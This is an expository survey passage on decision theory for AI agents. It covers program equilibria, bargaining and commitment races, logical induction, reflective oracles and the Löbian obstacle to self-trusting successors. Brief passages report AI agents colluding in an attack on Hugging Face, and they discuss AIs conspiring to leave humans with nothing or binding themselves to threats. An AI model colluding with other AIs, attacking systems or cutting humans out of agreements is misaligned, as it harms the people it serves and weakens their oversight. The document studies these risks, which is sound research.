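In other runs, each program had only partial information about its opponent, on a scale from 0 (no information) to 1 (knowing exactly which program it faced). In one case, programs cooperated only if they were at least 80% sure of facing an opponent with which they would cooperate. At a level of 0.47, the only equilibria were mutual defection, but at 0.48 a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared, and every simulated population reached it. If the short proofs in the open problem about proof lengths exist, full cooperation still emerges at high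 levels of information, but there is no longer a single threshold.

Duclaux and colleagues acknowledge that eight short programs are very different from two language models. Their work was partly prompted by reports of a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked the company Hugging Face. Some of the agents ended their own runs to obtain information for others. This resembles self-sacrificing cooperation, but it is not evidence that the agents were reasoning as FairBot does.

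Duclaux and colleagues suggest that designers should control what AI systems can learn about one another. This may be hard to combine with other safety work. Researchers are trying to make the internal workings of AI systems easier for humans to read, and an AI that could use the same tools on its counterpart could better judge whether that counterpart would stay silent.

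## When the better predictor gets the worse deal

The theorems about FairBot do not determine how two programs should share what they gain by cooperating. Slepnev, who first proved that FairBots cooperate, also invented a game about sharing. Soares and Fallenstein use it to show that an agent following UDT can lose to a much weaker opponent. In the game, two players each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets the number of dollars they wrote. Otherwise, neither gets anything.

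One player is a human. The other is a machine that follows UDT and can simulate the human completely. The human doesn't know how UDT works, but he has heard that the machine is a very good predictor. If he writes 9, he reasons, the machine will foresee this and write 1, because a dollar is better than nothing. He writes 9, and the machine writes 1. (Writing 10 would be riskier, since the machine would then get nothing whatever it wrote.)

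Slepnev (writing as cousin_it, 2010) called this the "stupid winner paradox" in *Another attempt to explain UDT*. Two superintelligences could presumably settle on $5 each, so the machine does worse against a human than it would against another superintelligence.

UDT refuses to pay in retro blackmail because the blackmailer's decision depends on the agent's policy. Here the human reasons only from a general argument about good predictors. A simulation of him outputs 9 whichever policy the machine is considering, so the machine takes the 9 as given and chooses its best response.

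Nesov thought this left nothing to explain. If the problem stipulates that the weaker player writes 9, that player is in effect a rock with a 9 on it, and the best reply is 1. Wei Dai answered 13 years later that the human is not like a rock, because he chooses 9 by reasoning that the machine will work out his number and adapt to it. UDT ignores its observations when it chooses a policy, but it does use the results of its calculations, including simulations. The obvious fix is an agent that also doesn't adapt to some of its own calculations. According to Dai, how to build one without causing other trouble is still an open problem.

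*Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma* shrinks the game so that the numbers run from 0 to 3 and may total at most 3. The interesting choices are then 1 and 2. Each cell gives the human's payoff first.

| | Machine writes 1 | Machine writes 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Human writes 1 | $1, $1 | $1, $2 |
| Human writes 2 | $2, $1 | $0, $0 |

The human can guarantee himself $1 by writing 1. If the machine predicts him correctly with probability p and gives its best reply to its prediction, writing 2 earns him 2p dollars on average. He therefore does better by writing 2 whenever p is above ½, and the better the machine predicts, the safer his demand becomes.

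Readers of the post pointed out that this is closer to the game of Chicken than to the prisoner's dilemma. In Chicken, two drivers head towards each other. A driver who swerves loses face, and if neither swerves, they crash. One reader said that God would lose at Chicken, because he would know that a determined opponent would not swerve. Another saw no paradox, since the human would do just as well against an ordinary player by showing his number and leaving the room. That is true, but an ordinary player could refuse to look at the number or leave the room first. The machine has no such defence unless it can decide not to use its foresight.

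### Computing the predictor's answer

Gary Drescher described a version of Newcomb's problem, called "agent simulates predictor", in which the agent has far more computing power than the predictor. The predictor cannot run the agent's program but can reason about it. The agent will simulate the predictor, learn whether the opaque box is full, and then take both boxes for the extra $1,000. The predictor therefore leaves the opaque box empty, and the agent gets $1,000.

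In 2010 a reader suggested to Slepnev that the agent could choose not to predict the predictor. Slepnev replied that the challenge was to find a general theory that gave this answer automatically. The formal versions of UDT at the time did not define when an agent should stop thinking.

A formal model in *agents that can predict their newcomb predictor* shows that the outcome depends heavily on what the agent and the predictor can each compute. It uses Peano arithmetic and ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, which can prove that everything Peano arithmetic proves is true. The agent uses proof-based UDT, working down from the best outcome, $1,001,000, to $0. The predictor looks for a proof of what the agent will do, and fills the box only if it proves that the agent takes one box.

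In the first case, the predictor searches all proofs in Peano arithmetic, while the agent searches proofs in ZFC up to a fixed length.

1. The agent's search is finite, so Peano arithmetic can establish its result by tracing the computation step by step.
2. ZFC therefore has a short proof that the agent takes one box exactly when Peano arithmetic proves that it does, which is exactly when the predictor fills the box.
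3. The agent finds no proof that either act leads to $1,001,000, but it does find one that taking one box leads to $1,000,000.
4. It takes one box and gets the million.

The second case swaps the two searches, so the agent can now trace the predictor's whole computation. If the box is full, the agent proves that taking both boxes leads to $1,001,000, and takes both. If the box is empty, it proves that taking both leads to $1,000, finds no proof of anything better, and again takes both. The predictor can prove all this within its limit, so it leaves the box empty and the agent gets $1,000. That is $999,000 less than the agent in the first case, which could not work out the prediction.

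A commenter on the model pointed out that the second agent cannot prove the predictor's axioms are consistent, so perhaps the agent is right to take both boxes. The commenter was still worried, because this agent proves that taking one box would bring nothing and never proves that it would bring a million.

### Racing to commit

In the number game, the human does well because he settles on 9 and then has nothing further to learn. If the machine had also settled on 9 before simulating him, both would have got nothing. *The Commitment Races problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) argues that advanced AI systems might often have to choose whether to commit before predicting the other player.

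Kokotajlo considers agents that choose only by expected consequences and ignore how their situation came about. Such an agent will threaten anyone who is likely to give in and unlikely to retaliate. Like the CDT agent faced with the virus, it will also give in to credible threats unless its reputation matters enough. When two of these agents meet, the one that commits first can largely dictate what the other does. In Chicken, the first driver to throw the steering wheel out of the window wins, but if both do so at once, they crash.

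An agent moves "first" here if it fixes its choice before it has learned or worked out what the other has committed to, regardless of which acts earlier in time. Both agents would be better off if each learned more before committing, but each gains by committing while it is still ignorant.

Kokotajlo argues that even an intelligent machine might make commitments that a human can see are foolish, because the pressure is to commit early and the machine may do so before it has become wise. As a toddler, a friend of his used to threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her sweets. Luckily, toddlers can't bind themselves to such threats, but an AI could by altering its code. Kokotajlo is not certain that the problem is a big one, but he would not be surprised if solving bargaining turned out to matter more than giving AI systems the right values.

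*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a post from April 2025, claimed that a superintelligence could easily resist this kind of influence by not simulating the other side until after making its own commitment. Within days its author reported a potentially fatal flaw. That left a way to stop a small overlap between two commitments from escalating into a disaster.

### Ten agents and a pie

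With more than two parties, the trouble can arise even when nobody makes threats. *Timeless Decision Theory* lists a puzzle from the economist Robin Hanson among the problems Yudkowsky could not solve. Ten selfish agents divide a pie by majority vote. Six of them agree to take a sixth each. Two of the six then propose a new division to the four who were left out, with a quarter for each of the two and an eighth for each of the four. All six gain, so they vote for it. Two of the agents with an eighth then join the four who now have nothing, and each of these six takes a sixth. In the table, letters stand for the ten agents.

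| Agents | First deal | Second deal | Third deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1/6 each | 1/4 each | 0 |
| C, D, E and F | 1/6 each | 0 | 1/6 each |
| G and H | 0 | 1/8 each | 1/6 each |
| I and J | 0 | 1/8 each | 0 |

The third deal has the same form as the first, so the process can go on forever. One of Yudkowsky's readers pointed out that game theorists call this an "empty core". The core of a game is the set of divisions that no group can improve on for all its members. Here the core is empty because in any division the six smallest shares add up to at most six tenths of the pie, and the six agents who hold them can vote themselves the whole pie. Even an equal split fails, since any six agents could raise their shares from a tenth to a sixth.

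Hanson was hopeful about a society of humans and AIs living under one constitution. The AIs might want to conspire to change the constitution and leave the humans with nothing, but some other coalition could outbid any new arrangement they made. Hanson concluded that there would be chaos and the old constitution would stay in place. Yudkowsky did not intend to rely on this. He wanted a formal theory of what ideal agents would do in that situation, so that one could prove they would shed the constitution "like used snakeskin".

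Hanson's argument, as Yudkowsky reports it, seems to prove too little. A majority could improve on its members' shares under the old constitution just as it could under any other division, so the empty core is no reason to keep the existing arrangement. The final division depends on bargaining rules that the puzzle leaves out. Some of Yudkowsky's readers suggested that agents would settle for an equal split if bargaining took time and might end without warning. Another reader pointed to a standard model in which players take turns making offers and their shares depend partly on how patient they are.

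Whether a coalition can bind its members matters even more. If six AIs could read one another's code and verify that each would reject all later offers, they could share the pie and end the cycle. Humans would find it harder to join such a coalition because they have no source code to show. Every agent would then have a reason to join the first binding majority, which would put all ten in a commitment race.

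### What counts as a fair share

*Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (DiGiovanni, 2023) distinguishes problems of collective action from problems of bargaining. In the prisoner's dilemma, the players agree on which outcome to aim for, and a conditional commitment like FairBot's is enough to reach it. In the number game, eleven pairs of numbers add up to exactly 10, and the players disagree about which pair to aim for. Committing to "I will write 5 if you do" helps only if the other player also had 5 in mind.

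Game theorists have tried to define the fair point. John Nash's 1950 solution is the agreement that maximizes the product of the two parties' gains over what they would get without a deal. In the number game with money as utility, this means maximizing x × (10 − x), which gives $5 each. In 1975, Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proposed that each party should get the same fraction of its largest possible gain, which also gives $5 each.

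The two solutions can give different splits when the parties' positions differ. Suppose A and B are dividing $10, and B has no use for more than $5. The product of their gains is still largest at $5 each, so Nash's solution is still an even split. But A could get up to $10 and B only $5, so Kalai and Smorodinsky's solution gives A twice as much as B, or about $6.67 against $3.33. If A insists on this solution and B insists on Nash's, they demand $11.67 in total, and there is no deal. Kokotajlo imagines two AIs that each resolve early on to punish bullies severely. One counts any demand above Nash's solution as bullying, and the other any demand above Kalai and Smorodinsky's. When they meet years later, these commitments lock them into a war.

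Mathematicians have already proved that each solution is the only one that satisfies a short list of conditions, and the two lists differ in one item. Nash requires that removing options nobody would have chosen leaves the outcome unchanged. Kalai and Smorodinsky require instead that a party never loses when the range of possible deals expands in its favour. Both conditions sound reasonable, and no theorem determines which one a stranger will have adopted.

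An agent could also commit to a fair demand and reject unfair ones often enough to make them unprofitable. When the machine in the number game foresees a 9, it could write 1 slightly less than five times in nine and write 5 otherwise. Writing 9 would then earn the human slightly less than $9 × 5/9 = $5 on average, so he would have no reason to do it if he knew the policy. But if he writes 9 anyway, the machine gets about 56 cents on average instead of a dollar.

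DiGiovanni thinks this policy solves bargaining only if nearly all capable agents adopt it, or if the other side chooses its own policy as the best response to this one. Neither condition is certain to hold. Agents may have to bargain before they are very capable, and two agents that accept the same decision theory may still model a problem differently. An agent that refuses to adapt its policy to the other side's also cannot be confident that the other side will adapt to it.

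Yudkowsky has proposed a procedure for agents with different ideas of fairness. Each starts with the outcome it considers fair and then works down a list of outcomes that are worse for itself and slightly worse for the other. If the fair outcome is worth 100 to both, the next might be worth 98 to the agent and 99 to the other, and the one after that 96 and 98. Unless one side's idea of fairness is completely skewed, the two should meet at a deal that wastes some value but is better than a fight. Neither can gain by starting from a more selfish idea of fairness.

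The difficulty is getting both sides to take part. DiGiovanni imagines two AIs with conflicting goals, Clippy and Friendly. Clippy is confident that Friendly will back down if they don't use the procedure. It expects that with the procedure, Friendly would have less to fear from a clash and would demand more, so Clippy opts out. Friendly could promise not to demand more if Clippy took part, but to check this, Clippy would have to verify what Friendly would have demanded in a situation that never arose.

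Caspar Oesterheld and the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer have developed "safe Pareto improvements" for people who bargain through delegates, such as AI systems. The people jointly change their delegates' instructions so that everyone ends up at least as well off as before, however the delegates would have played the original game. For example, two owners might agree that their AIs will treat the loss of a token sum exactly as they would have treated a war. The AIs then make the same demands and clash just as often, but the clashes do much less damage. This works only if the delegates treat the substitute like the original. If one owner suspects that less damaging clashes will make the other's AI bolder, he may refuse, much as Clippy does. DiGiovanni considers safe Pareto improvements the closest thing to a technical solution, but not a sure one. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research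 group that studies conflict between AI systems, published a research agenda on them in April 2026.

### Why updateless agents still race

An updateless agent arguably has no need to race to commit, because when the time comes it can do whatever a wiser version of its earlier self would have wanted to commit to. DiGiovanni accepts that this would prevent hasty mistakes, such as a commitment that overlooks an impartial solution another agent might favour. Even this benefit assumes that the agent can really decide this way and can convince others that it does.

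But an updateless agent also disregards information that would weaken its bargaining position, including what the other side demands. If both agents do this, they are back to choosing simultaneously. In the small version of the number game, writing 1 is worth $1, and writing 2 is worth 2q dollars, where q is the probability that the other player writes 1. If each agent starts out 60% confident that the other will write 1, each values writing 2 at $1.20, so both write 2 and get nothing. Each has followed the best policy by its own prior beliefs, but nothing guarantees that the two agents' beliefs are compatible.

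DiGiovanni still expects intelligent agents to avoid catastrophic conflict most of the time, because more kinds of agent will accept a fair demand than a greedy one. But DiGiovanni objects to treating this as assured. Both sides would do better with some deal than with a war, but an agent that does not know how the other will respond can still think war is worth risking.

### Which agents will exist

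The agent simulates predictor problem does seem to need new mathematics, namely a general rule for when an agent should act on what it can calculate. Sharing the gains is harder to settle by proof. Suppose that in the number game a fraction r of human players write 9 whatever the machine's policy, while the rest find out its policy and give their best reply. If the machine always gives way, everybody writes 9 and it gets $1 per game. If it always writes 5, it gets nothing from the stubborn players and $5 from the others, for an average of 5 × (1 − r) dollars. Always writing 5 is better if r is below 80%. The algebra is simple, but r is a fact about the players that no axiom of rationality implies. It may also change in response to the machine's policy, since people who meet machines that give way have a reason to become stubborn.

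Dai makes a similar point about timeless decision theory (TDT). He imagines a large group of TDT agents in which one has mutated into a CDT agent. Everyone knows this, but nobody knows which agent it is. When two agents meet in a prisoner's dilemma, a TDT agent cooperates because the other is almost certainly a TDT agent too. The mutant defects and gets a payoff of 3, while the others mostly get 2. It should therefore avoid turning back into a TDT agent or handing its decisions to one. Dai asks how anyone can know they aren't in the mutant's position, though he doesn't conclude that TDT is wrong.

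More theorems could still narrow the possibilities. One researcher, replying to Dai's 2023 post *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, expected unpublished work to show that agents of a certain kind reach outcomes in which nobody could gain without someone else losing. That would rule out the war between two AIs with different standards of fairness, at least for agents of that kind. It would not rule out the division that gives the human $9 and the machine $1, because there, as with $5 each, neither could gain without the other losing.

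AI developers will partly determine which agents exist. If a few developers agreed on one bargaining solution and built it into all their systems, those systems would have good reason to expect it from one another, whichever solution it was. These systems would still need a policy for dealing with systems from developers outside the agreement.

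## Deciding before a calculation is finished

An agent may need a rule for when to act on its own calculations even when it isn't bargaining with anyone. Counterfactual mugging is one such problem if Omega replaces the coin with a distant digit of pi. Omega pays the agent $1,000,000 if the digit is odd and Omega predicts that the agent would hand over $1,000 if the digit were even. The digit is even, and Omega asks for the $1,000.

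Until the agent works out the digit of pi, it has no reason to expect even rather than odd, so a policy of paying seems to be worth $499,500, as it was with the coin. Once the agent has done the calculation, the case in which it would have won the million is logically impossible, whereas the coin could have landed the other way.

To pay here, an updateless agent would have to ignore something it has calculated, as well as what it has observed. It cannot ignore all its calculations, because it needed some of them to value the policy at $499,500. It therefore has to choose its policy at some stage of its thinking, and whether it pays depends on which stage. If p is the probability it gives to an odd digit at that stage, paying is worth p × $1,000,000 − (1 − p) × $1,000, which is positive when p is above 1/1,001, or about 0.1%. The agent therefore pays if it decides while p is still above that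 threshold, and refuses if it finishes the calculation first.

A digit also differs from a coin toss in that someone can know it before making the offer. If Omega had calculated many digits and made offers only about even ones, an agent that always paid would lose $1,000 every time. So p has to be the probability that the digit is odd given that Omega chose it, and the agent needs to know something about how Omega chooses.

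### Why ordinary probability does not help

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes two reasons why someone who knows a computer's program might not know its output. The input may depend on a coin toss that the person did not see. Or the program may calculate whether the 87,653rd digit of pi is even, and the person has not done the calculation. Only the second kind of uncertainty can be resolved by thinking alone.

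Probability theory handles only the first kind of uncertainty. It requires that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. Suppose the 87,653rd digit is a 7. Then "if 1 + 1 = 2, then the digit is a 7" is a theorem of arithmetic, so anyone who is certain that 1 + 1 = 2 must also be certain of the digit. By the same argument, every theorem has probability 1 and every statement that can be disproved in arithmetic has probability 0. In Omega's game, p is therefore 0 from the start, and paying is worth −$1,000 however early the agent decides.

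I. J. Good recognized this problem in 1950. The philosopher Ian Hacking and others later proposed applying the rule only after someone has proved that A implies B. But the agent needs probabilities before the proof, and this proposal leaves open which ones are reasonable.

### Beliefs as market prices

Garrabrant and colleagues treat a reasoner's beliefs as prices in a market. Each sentence of arithmetic has a share that is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. A price of 50 cents means the reasoner gives the sentence a probability of 50%. The reasoner has to buy and sell at its own prices, which it revises every day. Meanwhile, a slow but reliable process publishes theorems. By day n, for example, it might have published everything Peano arithmetic can prove in at most n characters.

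The traders are efficient algorithms, meaning that a trader's computing time on day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n. Each day, a trader takes the prices so far as input and outputs what to buy and sell.

Suppose the reasoner always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents, and a trader buys one share a day. If the theorem appears on day 10, the trader has risked less than $5, and it makes 50 cents a day from then on. In general, a trader's holdings have a value under each way of labelling sentences true or false that fits the theorems published so far. The trader exploits the market if, over time, these values have a lower limit but no upper limit. The logical induction criterion is that no efficient trader exploits the market, and a reasoner that meets it is a logical inductor.

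A trader can correct the prices without knowing which sentences are true. Suppose shares in A cost 20 cents and shares in B cost 30 cents, and a trader buys ten of each for $5. If "A or B" is then proved, the shares are together worth at least $10, even if nobody ever proves A or B separately. A trader could exploit a market that kept offering these prices, so a logical inductor has to raise them.

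The criterion relaxes the standard in an older argument for the laws of probability, which says that someone who breaks those laws will accept a set of bets that is sure to lose money. Under the older standard, a bookmaker who knew one theorem the reasoner didn't could also arrange such bets. A logical inductor only has to withstand traders with limited computing time.

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computer program can meet the criterion. Each day, their program combines a growing list of traders into one. It gives each trader a budget and gives less weight to those further down the list. It then looks for prices at which the combined trader can gain almost nothing.

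Such prices might not exist if traders could react abruptly. Take the sentence "this sentence's price today is below 50 cents". Its shares are worth $1 if the price is below 50 cents and nothing otherwise, so a trader should buy below 50 cents and sell at 50 cents or more. If the trader switched suddenly from buying to selling, no price would be stable. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore require orders to change continuously with prices. A trader that buys at 49 cents and sells at 51 cents must then do neither at some price in between, and the program can set that price.

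### Two guarantees

Suppose a program can quickly write down an endless list of theorems that are very hard to prove. A logical inductor's price for the nth theorem on day n approaches $1 as n grows, even if the proof appears much later. If the price were below 95 cents on infinitely many days, a trader could repeatedly buy one share, wait for the proof and collect $1. It would make at least 5 cents each time and never risk more than a dollar. Garrabrant and colleagues compare the inductor to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who learned to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved claims after checking enough earlier ones.

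The inductor's probabilities are also guaranteed to approach the overall frequency of true cases if no efficient method based on the prices can pick out cases that are true more often than the rest. For digits of pi too distant to calculate in time, it learns to give about 10% to "this digit is a 7" and about 50% to "this digit is odd", assuming that there is no shortcut for predicting them. Omega's game requires a probability like this before the calculation is finished, which ordinary probability could not provide.

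Garrabrant and colleagues list 17 properties that people have wanted from a theory of reasoning under logical uncertainty. They designed their criterion to satisfy two of them, that a computer can carry out the method and that nobody can exploit it in practice, and ten more turned out to follow from it. This is good evidence that the criterion captures something about sound reasoning, though many of the results hold only in the long run.

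### No rule for action

A logical inductor has a different set of beliefs every day, and the theory doesn't specify which day's beliefs an agent should use to fix its policy. Very early beliefs can be almost anything. An agent that fixed its policy while it still gave "1 + 1 is odd" a 50% chance would pay Omega in a game based on that sentence. But if the agent waits too long, it will already know the digit when it fixes its policy.

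One might hope to calculate a safe date, after which the early mistakes are over. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that no program can do this for every sentence. Suppose a program could give a day after which the price of any theorem stays above 99 cents, and likewise for every other price below $1. One could then find out whether any sentence is provable by running two searches at once:

1. Look for a proof of the sentence. If one turns up, the sentence is provable.
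2. Look for a day on which the price is lower than the program allows for a theorem. If one turns up, the sentence is not provable.

One of the searches always succeeds, because the price of an unprovable sentence settles at some value below $1. But no program can decide in general whether a sentence of arithmetic is provable, so no program can give the dates.

The agent also has to consider what Omega would do if the digit were odd. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this with asking a mathematician in 1993 what would follow if Fermat's Last Theorem were false. The mathematician would have talked about unusual elliptic curves. After the 1994 proof, the strict logical answer was that anything would follow. A logical inductor probably has reasonable beliefs about the false alternative while the question is open, but nobody has proved this. Logical induction therefore does not supply the logical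 counterfactuals that UDT and FDT need.

A logical inductor also cannot direct its computation towards a decision. If a user wants to know about one digit, there is no obvious way to make the algorithm work on that digit. Garrabrant and colleagues describe their method as theoretically interesting but impractical, and hope that it will lead to useful approximations.

### Matching pennies

With enough time, an agent can work out any digit of pi, but extra time may not help it predict the choice of another agent that is also predicting it. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) considers matching pennies, a game in which two players each choose heads or tails. The first player wins a dollar if the choices match, and the second wins it if they differ.

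Suppose both players in matching pennies are deterministic programs with unlimited computing power, and each has access to the other's code. If the first plays heads, the second predicts this and plays tails. The first predicts that and plays tails, which contradicts the assumption that it plays heads. Assuming that the first plays tails leads to a contradiction in the same way. A correct prediction of either player's move gives one of the players a reason to do something else, whereas a proof that two FairBots cooperate leads them to cooperate.

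More computing power would not solve this problem. Suppose a program, Predict, correctly returns the output of any program. We can then write another program, Contrary, which runs Predict on Contrary's own code and outputs the opposite. Whatever Predict returns for Contrary is wrong. This argument is called diagonalization. A halting oracle would not help either, because it can predict ordinary programs but not, in general, programs that consult an oracle themselves.

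Game theorists usually allow players to randomize. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, possibly random, in which no player can do better by changing only their own. In matching pennies, the only equilibrium is for each player to choose heads with probability 1/2. But game theory starts with a list of players and treats them as different in kind from the rest of the world. Fallenstein and colleagues wanted agents that could treat an opponent as part of their environment, like a rock or a cloud.

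### An oracle that sometimes answers at random

Their solution uses another imaginary device, a reflective oracle. A program can ask it whether the probability that a given program, which may itself consult the oracle, outputs 1 is greater than a threshold p. The oracle must answer yes if the probability is above p and no if it is below p. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random, with any odds.

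This is enough to handle a program like Contrary. Suppose the program asks the oracle whether it will output 1 with probability above ½, then does the opposite of what the answer implies. If the oracle answers yes with probability q, the program outputs 1 with probability 1 − q. If q were below ½, that probability would be above ½, so the oracle would always have to answer yes. If q were above ½, the oracle would always have to answer no. The only consistent value is q = ½, where the program outputs 1 with probability exactly ½ and the oracle can answer at random.

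In matching pennies, let a be the probability that the first player chooses heads and b the probability that the second does. The first player asks whether b is above ½ and plays heads if it is. The second player wants to mismatch, so it asks whether a is below ½ and plays heads if it is.

1. If b is above ½, the first player always plays heads. The second then always plays tails, so b is 0, which is a contradiction.
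2. If b is below ½, the first player always plays tails. The second then always plays heads, so b is 1, which is again a contradiction.
3. So b is exactly ½. If a were anything other than ½, the second player would get a definite answer and b would be 0 or 1. So a is ½ as well.

The randomness comes entirely from the oracle, since neither program contains an instruction to toss a coin. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that agents that choose this way always play a Nash equilibrium, and that for every Nash equilibrium there is a reflective oracle that produces it. They use a fixed-point theorem to show that reflective oracles exist. For some finite sets of questions, one can compute suitable answers by writing down a game and finding one of its equilibria.

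But these are CDT agents, so they still defect against their own copies in a prisoner's dilemma. In the game about dividing $10, every pair of numbers that adds up to 10 is an equilibrium, including $9 for one player and $1 for the other. The oracle's answers would determine which pair the agents chose, and both agents would have to use the same oracle. The theorem therefore explains how two agents could have accurate beliefs about each other, but not how they should share what they gain.

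### A grain of truth

The agents in matching pennies already know the game and each other's programs. Agents that have to learn about each other face a further difficulty. A Bayesian agent starts with a probability for each of many hypotheses and revises these probabilities as evidence comes in. It can learn to predict its surroundings if it starts by giving the true hypothesis any probability above zero. Game theorists call this condition a grain of truth. In 1993 Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer showed that players in a repeated game who meet it eventually play something close to a Nash equilibrium.

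Large sets of hypotheses that meet this condition are hard to find when the other players are also Bayesian learners. For example, AIXI considers every computable environment, but AIXI itself is not computable. A world containing a second AIXI is therefore not among the first one's hypotheses, and vice versa. A larger set of hypotheses would usually make the best agent for that set more powerful too, so that agent would again fall outside the set.

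*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) uses a reflective oracle to avoid this problem. Its set of hypotheses contains every environment that a program with access to the oracle can simulate. The paper proves that such a program can also compute the best policy for a Bayesian agent with these hypotheses. An environment that contains several of these agents is therefore in the set, and each agent has a grain of truth about the others even though the others are equally powerful. This holds for any starting probabilities that a program can approximate from below.

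The solution still requires the agents to have an imaginary device. It also does not ensure that they act well, because they may be wrong about acts they never try. The self-predicting agents that Meulemans and colleagues study have the same problem.

### Hypotheses that run out

Real agents are much smaller than the worlds they live in, so the truth may not be among their hypotheses. Even AIXI has some incomplete hypotheses. Its hypotheses are programs that predict observations, and some programs get stuck and stop producing predictions. The probabilities of what comes next then add up to less than 1. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) ask how an agent should interpret the missing probability.

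Some earlier work treats it as the chance that the agent dies. Wyeth and Hutter give an example in which one act earns a reward of 1 at each step, and the other earns 2 but has a 50% chance of killing the agent before the reward arrives. Rewards are weighted by ½ at the first step, ¼ at the second, and so on. Always taking the safe act is worth ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + … = 1. Always taking the risky one is worth 2 × (¼ + 1/16 + 1/64 + …) = ⅔, so the agent should take the safe act.

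Wyeth and Hutter think it is just as natural to treat the missing probability as ignorance. The agent then considers every probability distribution that fills the gap, and it can value an act by the worst of them. This can change the decision. Suppose every reward is at least 1. The risky act then earns at least 1 at every step, worth 1 in total, plus an extra 1 for as long as the predictions last, worth ⅓. Its value is now 4⁄3, so it beats the safe act. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that the missing probability usually matches a real chance of death, and they show that treating it as ignorance can make the agent's values easier to compute.

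Infra-Bayesianism, which the alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy developed with Alex Appel, builds this kind of ignorance into every hypothesis. A hypothesis might specify every other observation and leave the rest completely open. The agent can learn such a partial rule even if the rest of the world is too complicated for it to model. It then chooses the policy with the highest expected utility in the worst case its hypotheses allow.

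For example, a cautious agent can choose between a certain $40 and an investment that pays $100 if a market rises. If it knows only that the chance of a rise is between 30% and 80%, the lowest expected value of investing is $30, so it takes the $40. A Bayesian agent that settled on 55% would value the investment at $55 and choose it. The cautious agent has some protection against a bad guess, but if it knew nothing about the market, it would turn down the investment for any certain payment, however small.

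Infra-Bayesianism can also represent Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor. The hypothesis does not specify the forecast, but it assigns the agent an infinite reward if the forecast is wrong. The worst case is then always a correct forecast, so taking one box is worth $1,000,000 and taking both is worth $1,000.

Under the same worst-case rule, an agent that has no idea whether Omega's digit is odd has to allow for every probability from 0 to 1. The worst case for paying is then a certain loss of $1,000, so the agent refuses. To pay, it would first have to rule out every probability below 1/1,001 that the digit is odd, and fix its policy before it finished calculating the digit.

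## An agent that must trust its successor

An agent that fixes its policy before it finishes a calculation leaves the details to a later version of itself. A self-improving AI goes further and leaves them to a successor that it has designed to think better than it does. Suppose an AI works the gates of a dam above a town and is considering whether to hand the job to a faster program. An act is safe if it does not flood the town. The AI cannot work out the program's choices beforehand, just as programmers whose chess program beats them expect it to win but cannot say which moves it will play.

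The AI therefore has to judge its successor's way of reasoning without knowing what conclusions it will reach. This is the problem of Vingean reflection, named after the novelist Vernor Vinge, who remarked on how hard it is to write a character more intelligent than the author. An AI that could not make this judgment would never improve itself, while one that made it badly might give its power to a machine with other goals.

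### The Löbian obstacle

*Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) studies agents whose decision systems approve the construction of very similar agents with similar goals. It calls these agents "tiling" because the same pattern repeats from one generation to the next. The most straightforward formalization fails because of Löb's theorem, which turns any proof of "if P is provable, then P" into a proof of P.

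Let T be the agent's theory, which might consist of Peano arithmetic and a description of the dam and the river. The agent performs an act only if T proves that the act is safe. It wants to switch on a successor that uses T and follows the same rule but finds proofs much faster.

1. The successor will perform an act b only if T proves "b is safe".
2. The agent does not know which act that will be. To show that the successor is safe, it has to prove "if T proves that b is safe, then b is safe" for every act b.
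3. By Löb's theorem, if T proves this statement for some b, it also proves "b is safe".
4. So T proves that every act is safe, including opening all the gates during a flood.

If T proves only true statements, it cannot prove that it does, so the agent never approves the successor. This is the Löbian obstacle. The agent keeps its goal, but only because it can never improve. Its refusal is odd, because the agent itself moves the gates whenever T proves that doing so is safe, and the successor would do the same.

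*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that the difficulty also arises outside arithmetic, in the standard logics of knowledge and belief, which underlie most models of agents in game theory, computer science and philosophy. These logics assume that an agent knows the consequences of what it knows, knows that it knows them, and knows whatever the logic proves. If the agent can also form sentences that refer to themselves, Löb's theorem follows. The usual axiom "if the agent knows P, then P is true" then yields a proof of every P. Logics of belief become inconsistent even with the weaker axiom that the agent does not believe a contradiction. The paper offers two replacement logics that avoid the problem.

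The obstacle arises because the agent gives its approval in advance. If the successor instead showed the agent a finished proof that a gate setting was safe, the agent could check the proof and accept the conclusion. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) suggests letting the successor think but not act. The first agent then only has to endorse individual judgements that a particular act is permissible. For a machine that modifies itself, this could mean putting some parts of its code off limits. At the dam, the old program would still have to approve every movement of the gates, and nobody could use the same method to replace that program with a better one.

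### A weaker theory for each generation

An agent can prove that a successor is reliable if the successor uses a weaker theory. Let T₀ be the original theory. T₁ adds to T₀ the axiom "if T₀ proves P, then P" for every statement P. T₂ adds the corresponding axioms about T₁ to T₁, and so on. Löb's theorem is not a problem here because no theory in the series has such axioms about itself.

An agent that uses T₃ can approve a successor that uses T₂. That successor can approve one that uses T₁, which can approve one that uses T₀. The last agent cannot approve any successor in this way, so an agent that starts with Tₙ can be followed by only n generations. Each self-modification uses up a level, whether it fixes a small bug or redesigns the whole system. Yudkowsky wanted designers to plan for a billion successive self-modifications, which would require starting at level one billion. A program could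 store such a theory compactly, since all the axioms follow one pattern, but its designers would have to decide beforehand how many changes the AI would ever need.

The designers could avoid choosing a number by starting with a theory that trusts every Tₙ. But the first agent would have to choose a single Tₙ for its successor, and that choice would limit the number of later generations. Mathematicians can extend the series much further, but every descending path through it still ends after finitely many steps.

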